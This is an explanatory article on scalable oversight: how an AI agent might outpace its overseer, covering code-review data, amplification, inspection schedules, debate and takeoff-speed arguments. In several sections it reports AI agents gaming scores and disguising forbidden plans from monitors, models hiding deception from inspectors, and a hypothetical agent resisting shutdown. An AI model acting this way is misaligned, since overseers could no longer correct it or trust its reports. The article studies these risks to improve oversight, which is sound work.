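# Can an AI agent become more capable than its overseer between or during evaluations?

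## How an agent can become more capable than its overseer

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check by themselves. In most proposals, an AI system (the agent) does some work and an overseer judges it. The overseer may be a person, another model, or a person assisted by models. The overseer's judgment may be used to train the agent or to decide whether to use the work.

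Oversight is easiest to trust when the overseer is at least as capable as the agent, because a weaker judge can miss mistakes and reward work that only looks good. An overseer that starts out more capable may fall behind within days if the agent keeps improving in training while the overseer stays the same. It may also fall behind during a single long task if the agent gains ability as it works.

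### A coding agent and its reviewer

Software teams have long used code review as a form of oversight. A programmer proposes a change to a shared codebase as a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it is merged. Coding agents now write many of these requests. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's own codebase, and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code as before. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change.

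OpenAI has published more detail about its own version. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer receives a proposed change, can open the rest of the repository and run code, and posts a comment where it suspects a bug. An engineer reads the comments and decides what to fix. Codex is the agent here, and the overseer is the engineer and the reviewing model together. (OpenAI also scores Codex's code automatically during training, with separate checks that aim to catch as many mistakes as possible and can afford false alarms. The reviewer that engineers see lets some bugs through so that its comments stay worth reading.)

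The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take the similarity as a sign that oversight has not weakened, but they concede that they have no clean direct measurement of this. The percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure how many bugs it missed.

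The human half of the overseer can also struggle to verify code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the same system, Trębacz says the aim is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it, and calls the region where it doesn't the "oh no zone". Several times Trębacz thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of digging that the reviewer was right. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments struggled to tell correct ones from incorrect ones in code they did not maintain.

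Often no person takes part in the recorded review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and among the 12,975 with any recorded review, 59% had only agents as reviewers. The relevant comparison is therefore increasingly between two models, and at OpenAI the agent and its reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues expect the raw intelligence of both to rise in parallel. Any advantage the reviewer has must then come from its task, since finding a flaw in a finished change usually takes less search than writing a correct one.

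They tested this by varying how many tokens (chunks of text) the reviewer could use. With a small fraction of the tokens the generator had used, the reviewer still caught a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. But as they lowered the limit, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The reviewer's advantage therefore seems real, but smaller on the kind of code it will increasingly have to judge. The test counted only the confirmed bugs, so it could not measure whether the reviewer found others.

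### Plans that rely on a stronger overseer

Some plans for safe AI have the agent act directly on its overseer's judgement. At each step, an approval-directed agent picks the action its overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this as an alternative to giving an agent a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it. A slightly wrong goal can lead a capable agent to terrible outcomes, and an overseer needs great foresight to spot the error in advance. Judging only the next step takes less foresight, so the hope is that an overseer slightly more capable than the agent will be enough.

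An approval-directed agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and its overseer, so its decisions are limited by whichever of the two is less capable. In chess, it would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not actually be good. If the agent is more capable than its overseer, there is also a danger that it will choose actions the overseer rates highly by mistake. Some of the actions it can think of will be of this kind, and searching for the highest-rated action is a reasonably good way to find them.

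Amplification is one way to get a sufficiently capable overseer once agents approach human ability. A person, or a model in that role, consults many copies of the current model, and the group can judge things that none of its members could judge alone. Distillation then trains a single model to reproduce what the group does, but faster and with less compute. Repeating the two steps should make both the agent and the overseer more capable, with the group always a little ahead of the model that learns from it.

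That margin, the lead, is how much more capable the overseer was than the agent when the overseer was last updated. These plans are attractive partly because they require only a small lead, but a small gain in the agent's capability can eliminate it.

### Two ways to use up the lead

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the agent keeps training while the overseer stays fixed, the agent's capability grows relative to the overseer's, and this gain accumulates until someone updates the overseer. The update interval is the time, or the number of training steps, between two updates of the overseer or between two evaluations of the agent.

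Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, shows how a model can become stronger than its overseer even in a scheme designed to prevent this. A model M learns to imitate Amp(M), a human answering questions with access to M. Whenever the target of imitation changes, Amp(M) also acts as overseer and inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. At each inspection, the overseer is at least as strong as every target M has learned to imitate. But M may still be stronger than the overseer, because it can surpass its targets if it finds a much more compact way of doing what they do. Hubinger adds that training has to achieve such compression anyway for the scheme to compete with ordinary methods. A model that has become deceptive might also start hiding it, so the overseer probably has to inspect M often enough to catch deception as it first appears.

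An agent can also become more capable while its weights stay the same. Within-run gain is the ability an agent acquires during one task or evaluation by thinking for longer, learning from examples and feedback in its input, using tools, or keeping notes that it can return to. For example, a coding agent might spend a day in an unfamiliar codebase, reading most of the modules, running several hundred tests and recording which of its assumptions turned out false. By evening it may understand that codebase much better than a reviewer who opens it for the first time, even if the two were equally capable that morning.

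The two routes call for different precautions. A developer knows when training has produced a new version of the agent and can hold that version back until the overseer has caught up. The developer has no comparable signal when an agent overtakes its overseer in the middle of a task. Even nightly updates to the overseer would not help if the agent overtook it between updates.

### A simple inequality

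Both routes fit into one line of arithmetic. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and does not come from the literature. Oversight holds while

lead > (growth rate × update interval) + within-run gain

The growth rate is how fast the agent's capability rises through changes to its weights. The lead includes any extra thinking time or tools that the overseer can rely on, so within-run gain covers only the agent's own gains during the run.

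Suppose the overseer starts 3 units of capability ahead of the agent, which gains 1 unit a week and 0.5 units during a run. Suppose also that every check comes with an update that restores the lead to 3 units. The numbers and the unit are invented.

| Case | Growth × interval | Within-run gain | Sudden gain | Total | Against a lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every two weeks | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Holds |
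| Checks every three weeks | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | Fails |
| Checks every two weeks, with one jump | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | Fails |

The longest workable interval is the lead minus the within-run gain, divided by the growth rate, which here is just under two and a half weeks. A sudden gain of 2 shortens it to under half a week, and the developer would have needed to adopt that shorter interval before the jump, when two weeks still seemed safe. If the within-run gain alone reached 3, no interval would be short enough, because a single run started right after an update could use up the entire lead.

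The assumption about restoring the lead matters a lot. If a developer tests the agent every two weeks but doesn't strengthen the overseer, the overseer's lead falls to 1 after two weeks, and the agent overtakes it before the end of the fourth week. Frequent evaluation helps only if it leads the developer to improve the overseer, or to stop training the agent until the overseer is better.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

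An agent can be more capable than its overseer in some abilities and less capable in others. HotHardware, drawing on Anthropic's account, reports that Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. A human overseer could therefore be far worse than such an agent at writing code but still better at deciding what the code should do. A strict comparison would need a separate inequality for each ability that the overseer's verdict depends on.

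*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) builds on this unevenness. It accepts that a human reviewer cannot judge every change made by a more capable system. It proposes that people instead judge the decisions and contracts (statements of what the software must do), because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes. A mechanical process then checks each change against them. The paper also separates authority from capability, arguing that an agent would not gain the right to make a choice by foreseeing its results more accurately than the engineers do. It marks both proposals as opinion. They would reduce the lead that a person needs, but oversight would then depend on whether the contracts capture what matters and whether the mechanical check is sound.

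Even an overseer that is more capable than the agent can judge its answers badly. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that must fill in part of a Sudoku grid so that the entries belong to some complete solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle but shows the overseer only part of its solution. The overseer can produce solutions of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's entries, so it cannot tell whether those entries belong to a complete solution. This happens because the agent had thoughts while choosing its answer that the overseer never had.

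A second example of the same problem uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If the overseer wants outputs that came from inputs beginning with 111, it cannot recognise one, however clever it is. Letting the overseer see the agent's reasoning is the obvious remedy, but jessicat notes that the overseer must then understand something of how the agent's mind works. Hubinger similarly worries that a weaker model might hide deception from a stronger overseer, depending on how good the overseer's tools are for looking inside the model.

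The inequality can also be too pessimistic. Where checking is much easier than doing, as it often is with code, an overseer can be somewhat less capable than the agent and still catch most of its mistakes. An agent overtaking its overseer is a warning that the main reason to trust the overseer's verdicts is gone, though the verdicts may still have some value.

An overseer's advantage in capability is no use if nobody reviews the agent's work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 61% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded review, although maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) followed code review at 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, and that share held steady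 throughout. The share was typically lower for AI-assisted requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a fairly small number of prolific people may account for most of it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it actually gets. It distinguishes both from oversight capacity, the expertise and resources available for oversight, which companies may leave unused because of cost or negligence. An overseer's lead over an agent is a matter of capacity, so the overseer can be well ahead even at a company where no one reads the code.

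### Four views of the same inequality

People who disagree about whether oversight can keep up tend to dispute different terms. Some expect the overseer to improve along with the agent. They dispute that the lead runs down, because they would build each new overseer from the latest agent and so renew the lead at every update. Others expect capability to jump past the overseer, and they doubt that the growth rate will stay steady enough for anyone to plan around. A third group expects the agent to get ahead while it is working, because they think within-run gain could exceed the lead however often developers update the overseer. A fourth group would tolerate a short lag. They dispute how much the update interval matters, since they think an overseer can fall behind for a while without disaster if it catches up before the agent does something irreversible.

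## The view that an amplified overseer stays ahead

Christiano argues that under amplification, every gain in the agent also strengthens the overseer, because the overseer is a person assisted by copies of the agent. For example, if training makes a coding model better at spotting security flaws, the copies assisting its reviewer get better at spotting them too. The agent can improve quickly without becoming more capable than its overseer, as long as the developer keeps replacing the old copies with new ones and the person and copies together still do better than any single copy.

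*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) argues that ten copies of an agent that together perform only 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. The copies can work one after another, so it matters less if a task is hard to divide among people working in parallel. Training also teaches each copy only to solve the problem it receives, which removes the politics and conflicting incentives that hinder human teams. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those difficulties, and the paper takes this as support for its assumption that several copies can outperform one.

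If this view is right, a developer doesn't need an accurate forecast of how fast the agent will improve. A surprise gain is still dangerous until the next update, but after that the overseer has the same gain.

### One turn of the loop

Call the model M and the person assisted by copies of it Amp(M). The loop runs as follows.

1. A person with access to copies of the starting model, M₀, forms the first overseer, Amp(M₀).
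2. The developer collects Amp(M₀)'s answers to a wide range of questions and trains the model to reproduce them. The overseer stays fixed during this step, so the lead shrinks. The result is M₁.
3. The developer gives the person copies of M₁ in place of M₀. This is the moment when the overseer is updated, and the lead returns.
4. The developer trains the model towards Amp(M₁), and so on.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that working as a group always adds 3 units of capability and that each round of training closes 2 of those units.

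| Round | Model at start | Overseer | Model at end | Lead just before the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The model gains 6 units over the three rounds, and its overseer is always at least 1 unit ahead. If the developer had kept the first overseer, at 13, the model would have surpassed it in the second round.

The table depends on two assumptions. The first is that the group adds as much to a model at 14 as to a model at 10. If copies of a very capable model gain little from consulting each other, the overseer's lead shrinks each round even when every update happens on time. The second is that training leaves the model less capable than the overseer it learns from, which is true of some training methods and doubtful for others.

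### The 2018 experiments

At OpenAI, Christiano and his co-authors tested the loop on five small puzzles with definite answers. In one, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. The other four involve tracing a chain of variable assignments, adding up the values of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern, measuring the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

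A short program written for each puzzle replaced the human and split hard questions into easier ones. To find where an item goes after 40 shuffles, the program queried the model for the item's position after 20, then for where an item in that position goes after another 20. It could look up the effect of a single shuffle directly.

The agent and the overseer learned together, through four processes that ran at the same time. The first answered questions using the program and copies of the model, and recorded how the program split each question and combined the answers. The second trained another model to predict those decisions, so that the researchers had to call the program less often. The third used this predictor in place of the program, with copies of the original model, to answer questions in bulk. The fourth trained the original model on those answers.

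The overseer therefore improved continuously, but Christiano and colleagues built in a slight lag. The copies of the agent inside the overseer used the model's weights averaged over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. The overseer stayed ahead of the agent despite this lag.

The model learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the correct answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, but the researchers called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. On the shuffling puzzle, they also compared the model with its overseer throughout training, separating the questions by difficulty, and found that the model was always less accurate.

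The comparison also showed that the overseer's lead depends on the agent's reliability. The overseer was slightly less accurate at each difficulty level than the model was one level below, because it needed several easier answers to all be right. If the model answers 95% of the 20-shuffle questions correctly and its errors are independent, an overseer that needs two such answers will be right about 90% of the time on 40 shuffles. That overseer is ahead of a model that can't yet do 40 shuffles, but the model's mistakes on the easier questions lead to mistakes in the overseer's answers.

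These results show that the loop can run stably without anyone supplying the right answers. They are much weaker evidence that it will keep an overseer ahead of a modern agent. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can break real tasks into useful pieces. The model also stayed below its overseer largely because it was learning to imitate that overseer. In many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expected developers to learn a reward function from the amplified system and then train the model to maximise that reward. A model trained this way is not limited by imitation, so it may find answers better than any the overseer could have produced, or answers that only look better.

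### Inspecting the model when its target changes

Even training a model by imitation doesn't reliably limit its capability. In Hubinger's scheme, imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, the overseer inspects the model each time the imitation target changes. This guarantees only that the overseer is as capable as the targets, and the model may become more capable than they are.

In the first round of the table, the target is 13. Amp(M₀) reaches its answers through a long exchange of sub-questions, and the model may discover a shorter route to the same answers. If the shortcut also works on problems that Amp(M₀) can't solve, the model might end the round at 13.5. An inspector built from M₀ would then be half a unit behind the model it inspects, even if the inspection took place on schedule.

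The inspector can use tools that look inside the model and can try inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour. Hubinger also suggests that it check whether the model is myopic, as something easier to verify than the absence of deception. A myopic model, in his sense, chooses each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences. The standard might be how close the output comes to what a large tree of people consulting one another would say. Such a model has no reason to prepare for later inspections or to sabotage them. If the overseer can confirm that a model is myopic, a slight delay in the next inspection matters less.

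Inspection can also hold up training. Hubinger warns that the scheme would be uncompetitive if models were rarely transparent enough to pass. Another of his proposals makes the overseer's verdict part of the training signal, so the model is trained both to imitate its target and to lower the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That could reduce the gap between checks to a single training step. But thorough inspections are likely to require a lot of resources, and a developer who used a less demanding approximation between them would also have to keep that approximation up to date.

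### How often to inspect

Hubinger's earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, gives a more exact timetable. Let r be the smallest number of training steps in which a model could go from trustworthy to able to fool its overseer. The developer keeps a trusted version of the model, Mᵢ, and saves the versions that follow. After r − 1 steps, before the model could have learned to fool its overseer, Amp(Mᵢ) inspects the saved versions. If it finds unacceptable behaviour, the developer goes back to the last version without it and retrains from there to fix the problem.

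Suppose r is 1,000 and the developer trusts the version saved at step 5,000. The inspection happens at step 5,999, which leaves 999 versions to search. The overseer can check one in the middle, discard the half that can't contain the start of the problem, and repeat, which takes about ten inspections. If the problem began at step 5,640, training resumes from step 5,639. This method works only if a fault stays visible once it appears, since the search could miss a fault that came and went.

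*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* defines r as the number of training steps until the model can convince the overseer that it is acceptable when it isn't. The model may become unacceptable well before that, but the timetable still works because the overseer can still see what has gone wrong. In effect, r is the longest safe update interval.

A developer has no obvious way to measure r beforehand. Setting it too low wastes inspections, but setting it too high allows a model to become deceptive enough to pass, and from the outside that model looks exactly like one that passed honestly. An interval that was safe for one generation of models may also be too long for the next if a new training method gets more out of each step, because the model can then change more in 1,000 steps.

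When Hubinger sketched this timetable in an online discussion, a questioner was puzzled that a larger r, which ought to make the problem easier, would give the overseer a longer sequence to inspect. Hubinger answered with the halving procedure. The questioner also asked what looking for attacks would consist of, and how anyone could be sure that it would catch every kind of attack without constant false alarms. Hubinger called this the hard part and said it was still very open.

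### Whether training stays "slow and continuous"

The timetable makes sense only if models change gradually. The questioner doubted that they do, because training could find ways to fool the overseer even if the model never planned to. Training favours whatever earns high ratings, so with enough computing power it might eventually find every flaw in the overseer's judgement. Hubinger answered that such a search would be "slow and continuous", so regular inspections should catch an attack while it was still developing.

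The questioner also objected that amplification is supposed to benefit from advances in machine learning, so its safety can't depend on training methods staying as they are. Hubinger agreed that nobody should count on training remaining unsophisticated, but he thought it fine to assume that it would be slow and continuous. An amplified version of some earlier model could then always oversee the current one. When the questioner asked why he assumed this, Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth in this way.

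The questioner was less sure, because people sometimes get better at something without a long series of small improvements, which suggests that algorithms with the same property are possible. Researchers might invent one, or a simpler training process might produce one. The questioner imagined adding pattern recognisers to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps. If the recognisers could predict where the weights were heading, they could set the weights to those values at once and skip the intermediate versions that the overseer was supposed to inspect.

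Hubinger's expectation is reasonable for methods that resemble today's, but it is less reassuring about methods nobody has invented yet, which were the questioner's concern.

Part of the disagreement is about how smooth progress must be for the timetable to work. The timetable requires that a model not gain the ability to fool its overseer between one inspection and the next, but some other abilities, such as long division, can appear suddenly. This requirement is narrower than smooth progress in general, but it is harder to test because a steady rise in average performance could hide a fast change in the ability to deceive.

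*Doing oversight from the very start of training seems hard* raises a separate difficulty. A model that has barely begun training is a "random soup of tensors" (arrays of numbers) with no coherent algorithms for an overseer to find, and it is far too weak to help with the search. Developers would therefore have to train it for a while before this sort of oversight could begin, and they would need some other reason to believe it hadn't become misaligned and capable in the meantime.

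A commenter on the post replied that performance rises smoothly with scale, and that developers could use an earlier or smaller model to help oversee a new one. This is a good answer for a company that already has a model it trusts, but it doesn't explain how the company came to trust that model. The commenter agreed that trust is hard to establish in the first place. For early models, Hubinger suggested relying mostly on people, if their tools for looking inside a simple model are good enough for them to understand it without help.

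### What debate and recursive reward modelling assume about timing

Debate pits an agent that is becoming more capable against an opponent that is improving too. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, propose training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge, who decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The agents learn through self-play, so when one becomes better at constructing a misleading argument, its opponent should become better at exposing it. The judge can be much less capable than either agent. Irving et al. even expect that a trained model less capable than the debaters could replace the human judge in most debates, since judging is easier than debating.

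Debate therefore depends on the debaters staying evenly matched over the course of training, rather than on the judge staying ahead of them. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they hope that training will be stable once both debaters are honest. But they note that the agents could learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an opponent that starts lying again.

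Later theory makes an exact match between the debaters less important, at least for some problems. The theoretical analysis in *AI safety via debate* allowed the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) considers problems that have a debate protocol with limits on how long the debaters and the judge may compute. For these problems, the debater defending the correct answer can keep to its time limit and still have the higher expected payoff, whatever strategy its opponent uses, so a dishonest debater that had moved ahead would still expect to lose. The guarantee requires that a suitable protocol exists and that training finds the winning strategy, so it doesn't rule out the unstable training that worried Irving and his co-authors.

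Recursive reward modelling, another leading proposal that Hubinger analyses, depends more on the order in which developers train their systems. A reward model learns from human judgements and then scores the agent's outputs during training. When a task is too hard for people to judge unaided, agents trained earlier on easier tasks help them, so developers must have capable helpers before they train an agent on the harder task. They must also keep collecting judgements during that training, because an improving agent will begin to produce outputs unlike any the reward model has learned from. The agent can then become too capable for the reward model to score reliably, even when the people and their helpers could still judge its work well. Developers using this scheme therefore need to track the time since the reward model last learned from new judgements.

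### Evidence that AI gains reach the overseer's side

The 2018 experiments used small models on puzzles. By 2026, researchers could test whether much stronger models help to align other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as an alignment researcher. They asked it to find training methods that would reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks.

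Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. Each one read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. Each then posted its score to a forum where the others could build on its work. The score was based on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. The researchers could not train the target on answers from a stronger model, so they couldn't pass on Opus 4.8's behaviour.

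For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They also mostly held up in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial scenarios over several turns of conversation.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with experience in AI safety research and gave them up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. In each case the best automated method overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the automated methods, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it benefits from luck. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour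 in which people choose what to measure and refine the promising methods that AI systems find.

A smaller experiment bears more directly on whether an overseer can cope with a more capable agent. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of model capability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and raised the model's alignment score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

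A model can therefore do useful corrective work on a slightly stronger one within days. But Sonnet 5 built on an early version that had already received some training on alignment-relevant data. Sonnet 5 was also trying to raise the audit score, so the result may be overstated, and it covers only the ten failures in the study. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements in any of their experiments would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where a capable agent would probably make its next gains.

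The automated researchers needed supervision themselves. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the researcher re-ran an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some it built training data to imitate the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported method. According to the paper, the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

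The study also depends on people already knowing how to measure each failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks with no such measure, where the people and the AI systems doing the work could miss the same systematic errors. A developer could then be confident that the next model was aligned when it wasn't, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage anything. Amplification would face this problem at every update, because each new overseer comes from a model that the previous overseer approved.

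Chen and colleagues also raise a concern about speed. Their method works quickly because each experiment takes half an hour, which allows hundreds of attempts. More serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment could then progress more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, better models would still produce better overseers, but the improvement would reach the overseer later than the agent, and the overseer's lead would shrink in the meantime.

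## The view that capability will jump past the overseer

Amplification keeps an overseer ahead of an agent only if the developer rebuilds the overseer before the agent overtakes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect that at some point an agent's abilities will grow too fast and too widely for this to work. They also expect the agent's good behaviour to break down at about the same time, when the overseer is least able to notice.

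Yudkowsky makes the case for this view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to think that advanced AI will kill everyone by default. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the scenario a "sharp left turn", in which an agent's capabilities start to work well far outside the situations it trained in, but the properties that made it safe do not. The agent doesn't have to redesign itself for this to happen. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack, which people acquired without being able to rewrite their own minds.

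### The argument in steps

Applied to an overseer, their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. General problem-solving skill transfers across domains. An agent that reasons well enough in the areas where it trained will also reason well in areas where it never trained.
2. This skill can appear over a short stretch of training.
3. The agent's safe behaviour does not transfer in the same way.
4. Developers can check an overseer's methods only on agents too weak to do serious harm.
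5. Beyond some level of capability, an agent whose safe behaviour has failed can stop people from correcting it.

The first serious failure is therefore likely to come from an agent that nobody can correct any more.

Only the claim about a short stretch of training concerns speed. The claims that skill transfers, that safe behaviour doesn't, and that weak agents are a poor guide to strong ones concern generalization. They would still matter even if a developer updated the overseer after every training step, because an up-to-date overseer can still rely on methods that no longer work.

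Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero as an example of how fast capability can grow. The program learned Go by playing against itself and surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. Go is an unusually favourable case, since the rules determine who won every game and the program can play as many games as needed. But the example does show that human ability is not a natural stopping point for an agent's progress.

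Yudkowsky considers the last step the most important. Developers can learn a great deal from systems too weak to kill anyone, but not from a mistake that kills everyone, so they have to succeed on what he calls the "first critical try". He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable, and expects that people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

### Why safe behaviour might not carry over

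Soares illustrates the problem with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains agents in video games and other simulated environments. The agents pursue objectives that the operators describe in English. The agents also let certain characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions as accurately as other questions. The company concludes that alignment is easy.

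Then one agent starts to generalise far beyond its training. OpenMind had trained it not to convince itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this training still works because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. OpenMind had also trained it to accept shutdown, but that training fails because a shutdown would interfere with almost any goal the agent might have. An overseer that rated the agent highly in every game could have judged the behaviour it saw correctly every time.

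Soares explains the difference by calling good reasoning an "attractor well". Many kinds of training push an agent towards the same ways of thinking, because these work in any orderly world. But they can serve almost any goal, and no equally strong pull draws the agent's goal towards the one its developers want. Yudkowsky makes a related point about feedback. Training corrects an agent's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions. But if the agent's goal matches its developers' wishes in every case they test, but not elsewhere, the agent makes no errors for training to correct.

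Frequent oversight does not remove this difficulty. Suppose an agent has learned to accept shutdown only because it never had a reason to resist in any game. The overseer could examine its behaviour after each training step and still see nothing wrong until the agent was in a situation where it had a reason to resist. Tools for inspecting the model's internals might reveal the problem sooner, if they still worked on that agent.

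Yudkowsky also considers when agents might begin to deliberately behave better to deceive their overseers. His rough guess, knowing nothing else, is that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear before this one and half after. If there were twenty such problems, overseers would first meet about ten of them in agents that might already be hiding things. Whatever the true proportion, any problem that first appears after deception does is harder to find by testing.

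Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in weaker models. According to Yudkowsky, they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise in stronger models. He thinks some can't be reproduced properly. An agent may be able to "escape" in a toy environment, but it doesn't face a real choice about whether to overpower its developers when it expects to succeed.

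### A weaker version usually comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, disputes the claim about speed. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the better one would. Christiano also accepted a reader's summary of his reasoning, which was that developers constantly trade off qualities such as generality and speed, and that the best available combinations tend to improve gradually.

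This kind of transition is called a slow takeoff, and his test for it is whether the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year. If he is right, a developer should usually be able to build an overseer from a model only slightly weaker than the agent. Many faults would also appear in weaker models before stronger ones arrived.

But "slow" here still means a few years of very rapid change. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. The post describes Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. At an even pace, the rise from 20% to 100% would be almost 7 percentage points every three months, so an overseer that a developer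 updated once a year would be badly out of date.

A weaker version also helps only if the developer uses it. Christiano's argument is mainly about the order in which systems appear in the world, while an overseer's lead depends on what happens during one developer's training runs. An agent could improve gradually over a six-week run and still end up more capable than the overseer if nobody rebuilt the overseer during that time.

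When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky objected to the suggestion that a slow takeoff means faster progress, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later. His objection affects how to describe the two views, but it matters less for oversight, which depends on how long the world has fairly capable AI before it has overwhelmingly capable AI.

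A more substantial disagreement is about what the weaker systems will be like. Shah and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed whether AI could help with alignment research before it became dangerous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected models' rules of thumb to deepen gradually until they amounted to the kind of planning that worries Yudkowsky. He took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Yudkowsky doubted that systems without such planning would ever do alignment research better than people. He thought any AI that could do this research well would be dangerous because the work is so powerful.

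The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested are some evidence against this, but they worked on failures that people already knew how to measure. Yudkowsky was talking about research that would really help align a far more capable AI, and he could fairly say that nobody has tested that.

One of Christiano's readers suggested that a sudden gain could still happen if researchers were solving a crucial problem with an algorithm whose computing requirements grow much too quickly with the size of the problem. A better algorithm would then bring a large improvement at once. Christiano replied that he knew of no example with significant economic impact, and that his view would change a lot if such cases were common. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* likewise finds no convincing argument for a large jump in AI progress, but treats the question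 as open.

### The evolution analogy

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on human evolution, which they think is the one case in which an outside process has already produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to spread their genes. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they invented contraception instead of adopting that wish. Yudkowsky adds that contraception came late in human history, during a burst of new technology that upset many old arrangements at once.

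Soares uses the same case to answer people who expect a slightly weaker AI to keep a stronger one in check. Humans fly faster and higher than any other animal and carry more cargo, so the arrival of one species sharply raised all of these records. Christiano replies that natural selection was barely selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that lead to technology. AI developers try to make every generation of models useful, so they are less likely to miss such a large improvement.

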